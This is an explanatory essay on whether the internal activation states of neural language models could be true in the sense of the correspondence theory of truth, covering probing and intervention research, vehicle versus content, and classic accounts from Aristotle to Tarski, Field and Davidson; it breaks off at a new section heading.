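# The correspondence theory of truth and the internal states of neural networks

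## The states inside a neural network and the question about their truth

The correspondence theory of truth is the view that something is true when it corresponds to how the world is. It is usually applied to sentences and beliefs. For example, the sentence "The city of Paris is in France" is true because the city it mentions is in the country it mentions. A less familiar candidate for truth is the internal states of artificial neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a language model (a network that takes in text and predicts how it continues) processes the sentence about Paris, a pattern of activity forms inside it and influences what the model writes next. The sentence is true, but whether the pattern could also be true is a separate question.

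In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with matching and mismatched pairs, ran the sentences through Meta's LLaMA-2 models and recorded the models' internal activity at the end of each sentence. They concluded that large enough models represent whether a factual statement is true or false. How significant this conclusion is depends on what a pattern of activity is, physically and mathematically, and on what it takes for a pattern to represent anything.

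### Units, weights and layers

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. At any moment, each unit has a number called its activity. Each connection has a number called its weight, which may be positive or negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry describes the basic calculation, in which a unit multiplies the activity of every unit that feeds it by the weight of the connection between them and adds the products. If two units with activities 0.5 and 1.0 feed a third through weights of 1.2 and −0.4, the sum is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Usually a further step adjusts the sum, for instance by setting it to zero unless it reaches a threshold.

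Engineers use a training algorithm to set the weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's output with the desired output over many examples, and shifts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activities change with every input. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, relates this difference to the one between standing beliefs and active judgements. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, and a network's counterpart of that standing belief would lie in its weights. The counterpart of an active judgement, made at a particular moment, would lie in its activities, which include the Paris pattern.

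Units come in layers, and each layer passes its results to the next. When a network processes the word "Paris", a layer of three units might have the activities (0.9, 0.1, 0.6). (The values in this and the following three-unit examples are invented.) This list is the layer's activation vector at that moment. It is also a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis for each unit. That space contains every activation vector the layer could have and is called its activation space. Inputs that produce similar activities are represented by nearby points. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, so nobody can picture their activation spaces, but distances and directions work the same way in them.

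### How a transformer gets from a sentence to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes these starting vectors as generic, because the one for "it" is the same in every sentence. The network's layers then refine each vector using the context.

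Two things happen at each layer. An operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "it" can come to reflect which noun the word refers back to. Then a small feed-forward network processes the vector at each position separately. Both operations add their results to the vector already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, and leaving out some rescaling steps, the rule is

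h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where h is the vector that enters the layer, h″ the one that leaves it, and MLP the feed-forward network. If attention contributes (0, 0.2, −0.1) to the Paris vector and the feed-forward network contributes (−0.1, 0, 0.3), the vector that leaves the layer is (0.8, 0.3, 0.8). The next layer starts from there.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To produce longer text, the system picks a likely token, appends it and runs the model again. The prediction is computed directly from the vector at the last position alone, so attention has to carry any relevant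 information from earlier in the text to that position.

In models of this kind, information travels only forward through the text, so the vector above "Paris" is the same whether the sentence goes on to name France or Peru. If any state formed while the model processes this sentence has the content that Paris is in France, the place to look for it is at "France" or later. Marks and Tegmark read their vectors above the full stop, using the fifteenth layer for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

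Such a choice is unavoidable because a transformer forms many vectors for one sentence. GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. If each word and the full stop count as one token, the Paris sentence has eight tokens and produces 96 vectors, or about 74,000 numbers. Larger models produce far more. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) examined seven open models with vectors of 1,600 to 5,376 numbers. Llama-3.1-70B, one of six models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), has 80 layers with 28,672 feed-forward units each, or about 2.3 million in all. According to *Prompt Geometry* (2026), GPT-2-small differs from current frontier models in width, depth and training data but not in structure. Experiments on small models are therefore informative about how such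 systems can work, though two networks with the same structure may well learn different things.

### Distributed coding

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes between local and distributed schemes. In a local scheme, each item has its own unit. This would be convenient, since one unit would become active for Paris, another for France and perhaps a third for the fact that Paris is in France. In a distributed scheme, a pattern over many units represents each item, and each unit helps represent many items.

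| Item | One unit per item | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.6) |
| Lyon | (0, 1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2, 0.6) |
| Tokyo | (0, 0, 1) | (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) |

In the local code, the three cities are equally far apart (about 1.41), and there is no unit left for a fourth. In the distributed code, Paris is 0.14 from Lyon and 1.07 from Tokyo, and there is room for many more cities. No unit is dedicated to Paris. The third unit is nearly as active for Tokyo as for Paris, so an observer can learn very little from its activity alone.

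The distances affect learning. Hinton and his co-authors imagined a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Training changes the weights on the connections leading out of the chimpanzee pattern. If the gorilla pattern is similar and uses the same units, those changes also alter its effects, and the network treats gorillas as more likely to like onions without any extra rule. A local code would need an added mechanism to get the same result.

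Training also tends to produce distributed codes. NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce English text, developed two characteristic patterns for vowels and consonants across all the units between its input and its output, rather than a dedicated unit for each. Barez and colleagues report that single units in modern language models often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human observer. Researchers have therefore turned to directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed proportion in which the activities of several units change together, such as "first unit up, second unit down by the same amount". In the vectors that pass from layer to layer, no operation singles out the axes of the individual units, so information may lie along any direction. Some of it may not lie along a straight line. The survey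 treats the linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists several counterexamples.

### Probes and interventions

To find out what information a vector carries, researchers often train a probe, a separate and usually simple classifier that predicts some property from activation vectors alone, without the text. With the distributed code above, a probe for "in Europe" could subtract the second activity from the first and classify a city as European if the result is positive. The results are 0.8 for Paris, 0.6 for Lyon and −0.7 for Tokyo, so the probe classifies all three correctly. In practice, researchers train the probe on labelled vectors to find the formula, then test it on vectors that were not used in training. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the procedure to telling from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are considering.

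In an intervention, researchers change an activation vector while the network is running and observe the effect on the output. For example, they could replace the Paris vector with the Tokyo vector halfway through the prompt "The city of Paris is in", let the remaining layers run, and see whether "Japan" becomes more likely and "France" less likely.

Marks and Tegmark did something close to this. They gave a model two city sentences labelled TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a request for the label. They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and stored the vectors. They then swapped these into the Chicago version one at a time, for each position and layer, and measured how far each swap shifted the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Most of the effect came from three groups of vectors. One probably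 encodes the city's name, another sits over the end of the statement, and the third already decodes into words such as "true". The second group is the most relevant here because it seems to carry something about the statement as a whole.

A successful probe is evidence that a vector contains certain information, and a successful intervention is evidence that later stages of the network depend on it. Neither result specifies what the vector is about.

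### Vehicle and content

Philosophers who write about representation distinguish the vehicle, which does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. *What the hell is a representation anyway*, a forum post on the interpretation of AI systems, illustrates the distinction with the lines on a map and the territory that the map shows. Where truth is at issue, however, the content should be how the map shows the territory to be, not the territory itself. A map can show a bridge that was never built and still have content, and if that content were the territory itself, the map could not be wrong.

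In a network, the vehicle might be a whole activation vector, a direction in activation space, or a pattern across several layers. The content might be that Paris is in France. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers confuse vehicle and content when they use the word "feature". The word sometimes means a unit or a direction inside the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. The confusion matters here because a vehicle's properties, such as a vector's length and position, are easy to measure, but having them does not make a vector true or false.

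The word "representation" also has two uses. Engineers often apply it to any activation pattern that correlates with the input or mediates between layers. In that sense the model trivially has a representation of the Paris sentence, and so does an untrained network with random weights, since it too forms a vector when given the sentence. Philosophers use the word more strictly. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes representations as entities inside a system that stand for, or are about, other things, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* entry mentions content, reference, truth conditions and truth value among the properties such an entity can have. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that, on this stricter use, a state does not normally qualify just by correlating with something outside the system. What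 the system does with the state also matters.

Landau and Keren accept the engineering use, but they object to using it to draw conclusions about reality that only the stricter use could support. Williams and colleagues see the two uses as closer together, because they presume that engineers chose the word believing that activation patterns encode information for the network to use. They may be right about the engineers' motive, but that belief still needs evidence in each case.

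### Three questions in one

The question "Could the pattern be true?" combines three separate questions, and evidence about one may not help answer the others.

*Does any internal state have content that can be true or false?* Much of what people report finding in networks is conceptual, such as a direction for Paris or one for cats. The concept of Paris is neither true nor false, unlike the proposition that Paris is in France, which a person can assert or deny and which is true. Chalmers gives an example that shows why the difference matters. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, activity for Paris together with activity for France does not show whether the network represents that Paris is in France, that it is not, or nothing so definite.

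The vector above the full stop might have the content that Paris is in France. It might instead have a content about the words, for instance that "Paris" and "France" often occur together in text, or that this is the sort of sentence people write. These contents are true under different conditions, so we can't say what the vector would have to match until we know which one it has. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that a model's output, too, must be mapped to a proposition before anyone can assess its truth. The conventions of English supply that mapping for English sentences. Activation vectors have no such conventions, and the candidates for what fixes their content include their causes, their effects on later processing and the training that shaped them.

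*Does the state's truth consist in correspondence?* Suppose everyone agrees the vector has the content that Paris is in France. A correspondence theorist adds that the vector is true because it corresponds to how things stand with Paris. A deflationist, who thinks there is very little to explain about truth, replies that calling the vector true adds nothing of substance to saying that Paris is in France. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) separates this dispute from the study of how systems come to get things right. On its account, correspondence sets the standard a claim must meet but leaves open how a person, an instrument or a language model arrives at the claim. Two philosophers could therefore accept all the probing and intervention results that Marks and Tegmark report, agree on the vector's content, and still disagree about what its truth amounts to. A third might hold a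 correspondence theory of truth for sentences but deny that the vector has any content that could be true.

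## What the correspondence theory says and what it requires

Whether the Paris vector corresponds to how things are with Paris depends on what correspondence is and what it connects. Histories of the theory usually start with Aristotle's formula, which doesn't settle either question. He held that people speak truly when they say that something is so and it is, or that it is not so and it isn't, and falsely when they say the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* calls the formula a muted version of the theory because it doesn't identify any part of reality that makes a statement true. Deflationists also claim it as an ancestor of their view. Elsewhere Aristotle came closer to the modern correspondence theory, writing that a man's sitting underlies the truth of "He is sitting".

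Plato reports an argument from the Sophists that false judgement is impossible. To judge falsely is to judge what is not, but what is not isn't there to be judged, so a person who judges falsely judges nothing, which is the same as not judging. Plato answered that a sentence has parts with different functions. In "Theaetetus sits", the name picks out Theaetetus and the verb ascribes sitting to him. If he is standing, the sentence is false, but Theaetetus and sitting both exist. The Sophists' argument would apply equally to a network state with the content that Paris is in Peru. Plato's answer would help there only if the state has parts, or something that functions as parts.

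In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas called a judgement true when it conforms to external reality. Like most philosophers before the twentieth century, he was thinking of judgements with a subject and a predicate, which are true when the predicate fits the object that the subject names. This leaves out conditionals such as "If it rains, the match is off". The British philosophers G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell removed the restriction by having judgements correspond to facts instead of objects. In 1912 Russell wrote that "a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact" and false when there is none, whatever the belief's grammatical form. Both men were arguing against the idealists of their day that the world exists independently of minds. Their formulation came partly from one of those idealists, Harold Joachim, who had stated it in 1906 in order to criticize it.

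Neither found it easy to explain the relation itself. In *Some Main Problems of Philosophy*, Moore maintained that people know quite well how a belief relates to the fact it refers to, even if they cannot define the relation. This is fairly plausible for beliefs, since everyone has some. But nobody is familiar in the same way with the relation between an activation vector and a fact, so Moore's appeal to what everyone knows does not work for activation vectors.

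### Two definitions of truth

A truthbearer is anything that can be true or false, such as a sentence, a belief or a proposition. A state of affairs is a way things could be, such as Paris's being in France or Paris's being in Peru. A fact is a state of affairs that obtains, or is actually the case. Modern correspondence theorists mostly choose between two definitions of truth.

- **The fact definition.** A truthbearer is true if and only if it corresponds to some fact. It is false if and only if it corresponds to no fact.
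- **The state-of-affairs definition.** A truthbearer is true if and only if it corresponds to some state of affairs that obtains. It is false if and only if it corresponds to some state of affairs that does not obtain.

The definitions agree about truth but differ about falsehood. On the fact definition, the vector that a network forms on reading "The city of Paris is in Peru" is false because it corresponds to nothing. But a table and any vector in an untrained network also correspond to nothing, so the definition would make them false too. Limiting the definition to truthbearers would exclude tables, but some philosophers doubt that anyone can specify what a truthbearer is without already relying on truth and falsity. With networks, people also dispute which vectors, if any, are truthbearers.

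A more important reason to prefer the state-of-affairs definition for mental or mechanical states is that it lets false states have content. A false belief has a content, just as a map that shows a bridge nobody built does. If the content of a state were the fact it corresponds to, a false state would have no content, because it corresponds to no fact. A state of affairs can be the content whether or not it obtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the correspondence relation can then simply be the relation of representing, or having as content. For the Peru vector, which state of affairs it has as its content is then a separate question from whether that state of affairs obtains. The second can be checked in an atlas. The definition also allows for vectors that are neither true nor false because they don't have a state of affairs as their content.

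This view requires a commitment to states of affairs that do not obtain, which Russell refused to accept. Lee, in *Russell's Objection to a Simple Correspondence Theory*, illustrates his reasoning with Jill, who believes that Paul is dead when he is alive. If her belief were a relation to Paul's being dead, there would have to be such a thing as Paul's being dead, and then her belief would be true. Moore felt a similar difficulty, writing that it is "not quite easy to see" how the claim that there is such a thing as what is believed differs from the claim that what is believed is a fact.

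Russell's solution in 1912 was to relate the believer to several objects instead of one. On this view, a mind believes truly when there is a "corresponding complex" that involves the objects of the belief but not the mind. Jill's belief concerns Paul and death, which both exist, but it is false because they do not form a complex. By 1918 Russell was stressing that a belief is a single fact and cannot be divided into the believing and a second fact that is believed, because when the belief is false there is no second fact. Similarly, it is a fact that a network's layer has certain activities at a certain moment, regardless of where Paris is.

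Readers who dislike unrealised states of affairs can use truth conditions instead. A vector's truth condition is what the world must be like for the vector to be true, and a vector has one even if the world does not meet it. Either way, the account must assign the same kind of content to false states as to true ones. In his chapter *Truth and Falsehood*, Russell contrasts belief with acquaintance, his term for direct awareness of a thing. Belief can be mistaken, but acquaintance cannot, because whatever a person is acquainted with must be something. A network state that merely registered whatever was present would resemble acquaintance, and calling it true would add nothing.

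"Belief" can mean the state of believing or what someone believes, and many philosophers hold that only the latter is strictly true or false. A vector would then be true only in a derived sense, by having a true proposition as its content. Correspondence would still matter for the vector, though. On one popular view, the proposition that Paris is in France consists of Paris, France and the relation between them. A true proposition of that kind is itself a fact, so it doesn't correspond to one. A sentence or a mental state is still distinct from the fact, so the relation between the two still needs explaining. Moore (in 1927) and David Armstrong (in 1973) went further, holding that only the state of believing corresponds to a fact and that the proposition counts as true because the state corresponds. This has the awkward result that there are no truths that nobody believes.

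### Correlation and shared structure

J. L. Austin, writing in 1950, held that correspondence comes from linguistic conventions, which pair each statement as a whole with a state of affairs. The statement does not have to resemble the state of affairs or have parts that match its parts. Similarly, a red flag on a beach indicates that swimming is dangerous, although no part of the flag stands for swimming or for danger.

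This works for flags because there are only a few of them. English has no limit on its sentences, and most readers will never have seen "The city of Lyon is in Peru" before, yet they understand it. A convention for that particular sentence can't explain how. It seems that a small stock of conventions about words and their combinations determines the truth conditions of all the sentences. A list that paired whole activation vectors with states of affairs would have the same defect, since it would have no entry for a vector the network had never formed. Without conventions for activation vectors, Austin's account would also need some other way to pair them with states of affairs.

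Russell and the early Wittgenstein thought instead that a truth and its fact share a structure. The sentence "Paris is in France" contains a name for the city, a name for the country and an expression for the relation, and the fact contains the city, the country and the relation, arranged in a matching way. The sentence corresponds to the fact because its parts correspond to the parts of the fact. This view explains how new sentences can correspond to facts, since they combine familiar parts. It also answers George Berkeley's objection that thoughts can resemble only other thoughts. The thought that the cat is on the mat doesn't physically resemble a cat, but it can resemble the cat's being on the mat in structure.

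The match is imperfect even in simple cases. Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, observed that "A precedes B" is a relation between three words, while the speaker wants to assert a relation between two things. The difficulty grows with "not", "or" and "if", because a strict match would require objects in the world for those words to stand for. Austin accused defenders of the whole approach of reading the features of language back into the world. They reply that language may have its structure because the world has that structure, and that they will assume so unless there is a specific reason for doubt.

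Without measurement, it would be rash to assume that a network's vectors share the structure of facts. Their structure comes from training rather than design, and the three numbers in (0.9, 0.1, 0.6) are not names of three things. Any shared structure probably lies in the relations among many vectors, as structural theories of mental representation propose, rather than in a part-by-part match between one vector and one fact.

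### Logical atomism

Russell and Wittgenstein knew that they could not have a separate fact for every truth. Their programme of logical atomism, developed between about 1918 and 1921, explains truth in two stages. Elementary truthbearers are true when they correspond to atomic facts, which consist of things with properties or things in relations. Rules then determine the truth of everything more complex:

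- "Not p" is true if and only if "p" is false.
- "p and q" is true if and only if "p" is true and "q" is true.
- "p or q" is true if and only if "p" is true or "q" is true.

If "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru" count as elementary sentences, "Paris is in France or Paris is in Peru" is true because its first half corresponds to an atomic fact, and no disjunctive fact is needed. Russell warned his audience not to look around the world for an object called "or". On this view, logical complexity belongs to language or thought, and the world contains only atomic facts. Not every truth corresponds to a fact, but correspondence between elementary sentences and atomic facts still explains every truth.

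The programme soon ran into cases that its rules do not cover. Whether "If Paris were in Peru, its residents would speak Spanish" is true does not depend only on whether its two halves are true. Generalisations such as "Every capital has a mayor" are also a problem. Wittgenstein wanted to treat them as long conjunctions with one clause for each instance, while Russell thought that there had to be general facts. Neither of them produced a convincing list of the elementary truthbearers. The lack of such a list would be a serious problem for anyone applying atomism to a network, since nothing about a vector of 768 numbers indicates whether its content is elementary or complex.

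### Tarski and the truth of one sentence

In the 1930s the Polish logician Alfred Tarski showed how to extend the strategy to the parts of elementary sentences, so that truth depends on what names refer to and what predicates apply to. In *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, Field (1972) sets out the method as he thinks Tarski should have presented it, for a small language with names, predicates and function expressions. A function expression, such as "the father of", forms a term for one thing from a term for another. Four of Field's rules, together with some information about what the words refer to, are enough to derive the truth of "The capital of France is not in Asia".

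1. A name denotes whatever its users refer to with it. English speakers use "France" to refer to France, so "France" denotes France.
2. A function expression followed by a term denotes an object *a* if the term denotes some object *b* and the pair (*a*, *b*) fulfils the function expression. The pair (Paris, France) fulfils "the capital of", so "the capital of France" denotes Paris.
3. A predicate combined with a term is true if and only if the predicate applies to the object that the term denotes. The predicate "is in Asia" applies to Tokyo but not to Paris, so "The capital of France is in Asia" is not true.
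4. The negation of a sentence is true if and only if the sentence is not true. So "The capital of France is not in Asia" is true.

Similarly, the relation "is in" applies to ordered pairs, and (Paris, France) satisfies it while (France, Paris) does not. For "Everything is in Asia", the method treats the variable x as a temporary name and assigns it each object in turn. The sentence is true only if "x is in Asia" is true on every assignment.

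The derivation mentions Paris, France and Asia but no facts, not even a negative fact about Paris and Asia. It also explains the falsehood in the third step without appealing to a state of affairs that fails to obtain. This is close to Plato's solution, in which a name picks something out and a predicate does or does not apply to it. Philosophers disagree about whether Tarski's own definition counts as a correspondence theory, but the version that includes reference makes truth depend on relations between words and things.

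It also requires a truthbearer with parts such as names, predicates and negation signs, because the rules operate on these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is unclear whether anything except a sentence has such parts. Some philosophers think that human thought takes place in an inner language with sentences. If a network has nothing comparable, its states may still be true or false, but a derivation like the one above will not show why.

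### Field's demand

Each of the first three steps relies on information about reference that the rules do not supply: what "France" denotes, which pairs fulfil "the capital of", and what "is in Asia" applies to. Tarski wanted to avoid such unexplained notions because he thought they would make truth hard to reconcile with physicalism, the view that physical facts ultimately explain all other facts. His solution amounts to listing every case. For example, a German name denotes an object if and only if the name is "Frankreich" and the object is France, or the name is "Deutschland" and the object is Germany, and so on for every name. Tarski considered the problem solved because "denotes" does not appear after "if and only if".

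Field objects that the list is correct but explains nothing. He compares it with a list of valences, the numbers that chemists use to predict which elements combine and in what proportions. A nineteenth-century chemist could have defined valence by listing each element with its number, +1 for potassium, −2 for sulphur and so on. Every entry would have been right, but the list would not have explained why potassium's valence is +1. Physicists later explained that by the structure of atoms. Similarly, "Schnee ist weiss" is true partly because snow is white and partly because of whatever connects those German sounds to snow and to whiteness. Field adds that by Tarski's standard, witchcraft would be compatible with physics as long as witches cast a finite number of spells, because one could define "casts a spell on" by listing the witches and their victims.

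A researcher could easily make a list of this kind for a neural network, writing that one direction in activation space stands for Paris and another for Tokyo, and a good probe might confirm every entry. The list would still not explain why the first direction is about the city and not, for example, the word "Paris". The label comes from the researcher, who already knows what the input sentence means.

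Field looked for the missing explanation in causal theories of reference, which Saul Kripke and others were then developing. On such a theory, "Cicero" refers to Cicero because a chain of uses leads from present-day speakers back to the people who knew him. Field did not expect causes to explain reference completely, but he thought physicalists could keep the notion of denotation only if some theory of this general type was possible.

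Donald Davidson disagreed. He held that reference and satisfaction are theoretical constructs that help explain the truth of whole sentences and need no explanation themselves, causal or otherwise. This view has some merit, because a sentence's truth can be more definite than the reference of its words. Isaac Newton's word "mass" does not clearly refer to either of two quantities that physicists now distinguish, yet his claim that the earth has a greater mass than the moon was surely true. But Davidson's position is easier to defend for English than for neural networks. People widely agree on the truth conditions of English sentences, so we can judge a theory of reference by whether it yields them. With activation vectors, the truth conditions of the whole are as uncertain as the reference of the parts, so Field's demand is harder to set aside.

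### Objections to facts

Many critics of the theory object to facts rather than to correspondence. Their best-known example is negative truths. "Paris is not in Peru" is true, but it is hard to find anything in the world for it to correspond to. Russell reluctantly accepted negative facts. Armstrong proposed a single "totality fact", that the positive facts are all the facts there are. Paris's being in Peru is not among them, so Paris is not in Peru. An atomist can also say that the sentence is true just because "Paris is in Peru" corresponds to no fact, but must then accept that nothing in particular makes some truths true.

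Russell later made another suggestion, which applies directly to beliefs. He described a belief as a picture together with a "yes-feeling" or a "no-feeling". A belief with a yes-feeling is true if some fact resembles the picture, and a belief with a no-feeling is true if no fact does. A negative belief can therefore be true without a negative fact. Talk of feelings may not suit a network, but any account of its states must still distinguish accepting a content from rejecting it. A state that represents Paris as being in Peru need not be false, because the network may go on to treat that content as rejected.

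Disjunctions raise a puzzle about what facts are composed of. If a disjunctive fact corresponds to "Paris is in France or Paris is in Peru", its constituents should match the two halves of the sentence, but only one half is true, so the constituents cannot both be facts. The state-of-affairs definition allows a disjunctive state of affairs to obtain even though one of its constituents does not. The atomist's reply, that one atomic fact is enough to make the disjunction true, seems simpler.

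A more general suspicion is that facts are not independent of the sentences that state them. People pick out facts with that-clauses, as in "the fact that Paris is in France", and it seems that anyone could produce a fact by putting "the fact that" in front of a true sentence. W. V. O. Quine thought that philosophers project facts from true sentences "for the sake of correspondence", and P. F. Strawson had made a similar complaint in 1950. If they are right, it is trivial that true sentences match facts.

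Defenders of facts answer that objects alone are not enough. Suppose Anna loves Ben but he does not love her. "Anna loves Ben" is then true and "Ben loves Anna" is false, though both involve Anna, Ben and loving, so the difference must lie in how these are combined. Defenders also point out that people can see facts. Seeing that the cat is on the mat is different from seeing the cat, the mat or both. Other philosophers replace facts with events or particular instances of properties, such as this apple's redness, which look less like sentences. Someone who follows Tarski's method can do without facts altogether. So even if the suspicion about facts is justified, it counts only against correspondence theories that rely on them, not against the idea that truth is a relation to the world.

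### The slingshot

Davidson's 1969 argument was meant as a more serious objection. Its conclusion is that if a true sentence corresponds to any fact, it corresponds to every fact, so "corresponds to the fact that Paris is in France" means no more than "is true". Philosophers call arguments of this type slingshots, after the weapon David used against Goliath, because they are short arguments against major theories. Davidson's has two premises.

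- **Equivalence.** After the words "the fact that", one may replace a sentence with any logically equivalent sentence.
- **Substitution.** If one may exchange two singular terms for the same thing in a sentence, one may also exchange them when that sentence follows "the fact that".

The argument also uses the odd description "the x such that x is Diogenes and Paris is in France", which picks out Diogenes if Paris is in France and nothing otherwise. Now let S be a sentence that corresponds to the fact that Paris is in France.

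1. S corresponds to the fact that Paris is in France.
2. "Paris is in France" is logically equivalent to "The x such that x is Diogenes and Paris is in France is the same as the x such that x is Diogenes". By Equivalence, S corresponds to the fact that the longer sentence expresses.
3. Tokyo is in Japan, so "the x such that x is Diogenes and Tokyo is in Japan" also picks out Diogenes. By Substitution, it can replace the description that mentions Paris.
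4. The resulting sentence is logically equivalent to "Tokyo is in Japan". By Equivalence again, S corresponds to the fact that Tokyo is in Japan.

The argument uses only the truth of the sentence about Tokyo, so it would work with any other true sentence. All true sentences then correspond to one Big Fact. Davidson had already used a similar argument in *Truth and Meaning* (1967), with classes in place of Diogenes. There he concluded that all sentences with the same truth value refer to the same thing, and that a sentence's meaning therefore cannot be what it refers to, since otherwise all true sentences would be synonymous. Applied to networks, the 1969 argument would imply that a true vector about Paris and a true vector about Tokyo correspond to the same thing.

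The correspondence theorist needs to reject only one premise, and there are good reasons to reject either. Step 2 assumes that logically equivalent sentences express the same fact, but it brings Diogenes into a fact that had nothing to do with him. Logical equivalence may be necessary for two sentences to express the same fact without being sufficient. Substitution is plausible for proper names like "Paris" but much less so for descriptions that begin "the x such that", which behave differently in logic and may not be singular terms.

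So the slingshot does not refute the theory, but a theorist who rejects Equivalence must say when two sentences express the same fact. The natural answer is that they must concern the same objects, properties and relations. That answer makes the content of a state rather fine-grained, and evidence that a network treats two inputs as equivalent would not be enough to establish that content.

Other critics argue that if truth were correspondence, nobody could know anything, because nobody can step outside their own mind to compare a thought with reality. The same might be said of a language model, which never compares its internal states with the world. The reply is that a definition of truth need not provide a test for it. Water is H₂O, but people knew that the Nile contained water long before they knew any chemistry. Likewise, a state could correspond to a fact even if the system containing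 it had no means of comparing the two.

### What truthmaker theory changes

Truthmaker theory keeps the idea that truth depends on the world but drops most of the correspondence theory's other commitments. Its central principle is that every truth has a truthmaker, something that makes it true. A truthmaker does not have to be a fact. Paris itself might make it true that Paris exists, and an event might make it true that a war broke out. Truths and truthmakers also do not have to match one to one. Paris's being in France makes it true both that Paris is in France and that some city is in France, and Lyon's being in France would be enough to make the second true.

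This removes the need to find a fact with the same structure as each truth. A distributed activation pattern could be true without mirroring its truthmaker part by part. But the principle is not a definition of truth, since "x is true if and only if something makes x true" is circular. Truthmaking also seems to run only from the world to the truth, whereas correspondence runs both ways. Many truthmaker theorists are more interested in what exists than in what truth is. Their theory doesn't help determine what the Paris vector represents.

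### How many philosophers accept the theory

The website PhilPapers asked professional philosophers for their view of truth in 2009 and again in 2020. The 2009 survey went to the faculty of 99 leading departments. The 2020 survey covered a much wider group, of whom 1,643 answered the question about truth. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 51.4% of them accepted or leaned towards correspondence, including those who chose more than one answer. The table counts only philosophers who chose a single view. "Epistemic" theories tie truth to what people could justify or come to know.

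| View of truth | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments | 2020, all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 50.8% | 44.4% | 48.3% |
| Deflationary | 24.8% | 23.8% | 22.2% |
| Epistemic | 6.9% | 5.4% | 8.8% |
| Other | 17.5% | 26.4% | 20.7% |

The two figures just above 50% describe different populations, so they don't show that support for correspondence held steady. In departments like those of 2009, it fell by about six points. Most of the loss went to "other", which in the first two columns includes people who skipped the question. The 2020 form also made it easier to endorse several answers. Among philosophers who took part in both rounds, support fell only from 48.1% to 46.3%, so few of them seem to have changed their minds. Correspondence remains the most popular view by a wide margin, but the survey had no question about what its supporters take correspondence to be.

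### Correspondence depends on content

Every version of the theory relies on something outside the theory to link a truthbearer to the world. The state-of-affairs definition relies on the relation between a state and its content, Austin on conventions, the structural view on what the parts stand for, and Tarski's method on reference and satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, as far as the intelligibility of correspondence is concerned, the theory stands or falls "with the general theory of reference and intentionality". Correspondence is therefore neither more nor less mysterious than intentionality, or aboutness, which is the property that a thought about Paris has and a pebble lacks.

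Philosophers agree much less about aboutness than about truth. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 717 philosophers answered a question about what intentionality, or aboutness, is based on. Theories that appeal to causes or functions had the most support, at 34.7%. Interpretation, on which a state has the content that makes best sense of the system as a whole, had 15.1%. Smaller shares held that aboutness has no further explanation (13.7%), that it comes from conscious experience (12.6%) or that it comes from a state's role in inference (9.5%). Some respondents chose more than one answer.

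A correspondence theorist can usually set this dispute aside, because English speakers already know what "Paris is in France" means and can check an atlas. They don't already know what the vector above the full stop means, so a theory first has to explain what gives the vector its content. It also has to assign the vector a content even when the sentence is false.

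## Which internal states could be true or false

We have to specify a state before a theory can explain what gives it its content. Sentences in written English are easy to pick out because capital letters and full stops separate them, but a network's activity has no such marks. The activity at the end of "The city of Paris is in France" could count as one state or as several thousand, and how we divide it affects whether any of it could be true.

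### Candidates for the vehicle

The smallest candidate is the activity of a single unit. Some units respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to say what their activity represents.

Researchers more often choose a direction in activation space. A certain amount of activity along that direction at a particular moment is a state of the network that could be true or false. The direction itself is not true on one occasion and false on another, because, like a word in a dictionary, it exists even while the network is processing something unrelated.

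Another candidate is a region of activation space, such as the points that a probe classifies as "in Europe". The vector for Paris varies slightly with the surrounding words, and it would be odd if its content changed every time. If the vehicle is the vector's presence in a region, these small variations don't change the content unless the vector crosses a boundary.

Whole vectors are less suitable as bearers of truth or falsity, because one vector can carry several pieces of information. Suppose the vector at the full stop carries the information that Paris is in France, that the text is in English and that a sentence has just ended. If the vector is a single vehicle, its content is the conjunction of all three, and a mistake about the language would make it false even if it was right about Paris. The weights raise the same problem on a larger scale, because they hold everything the network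 has retained from training. If all the weights were a single vehicle, it would be true only if nothing the network had learned was false. To say that a network is right about Paris and wrong about Lima, one therefore needs to find smaller vehicles within the vector or the weights.

### More features than units

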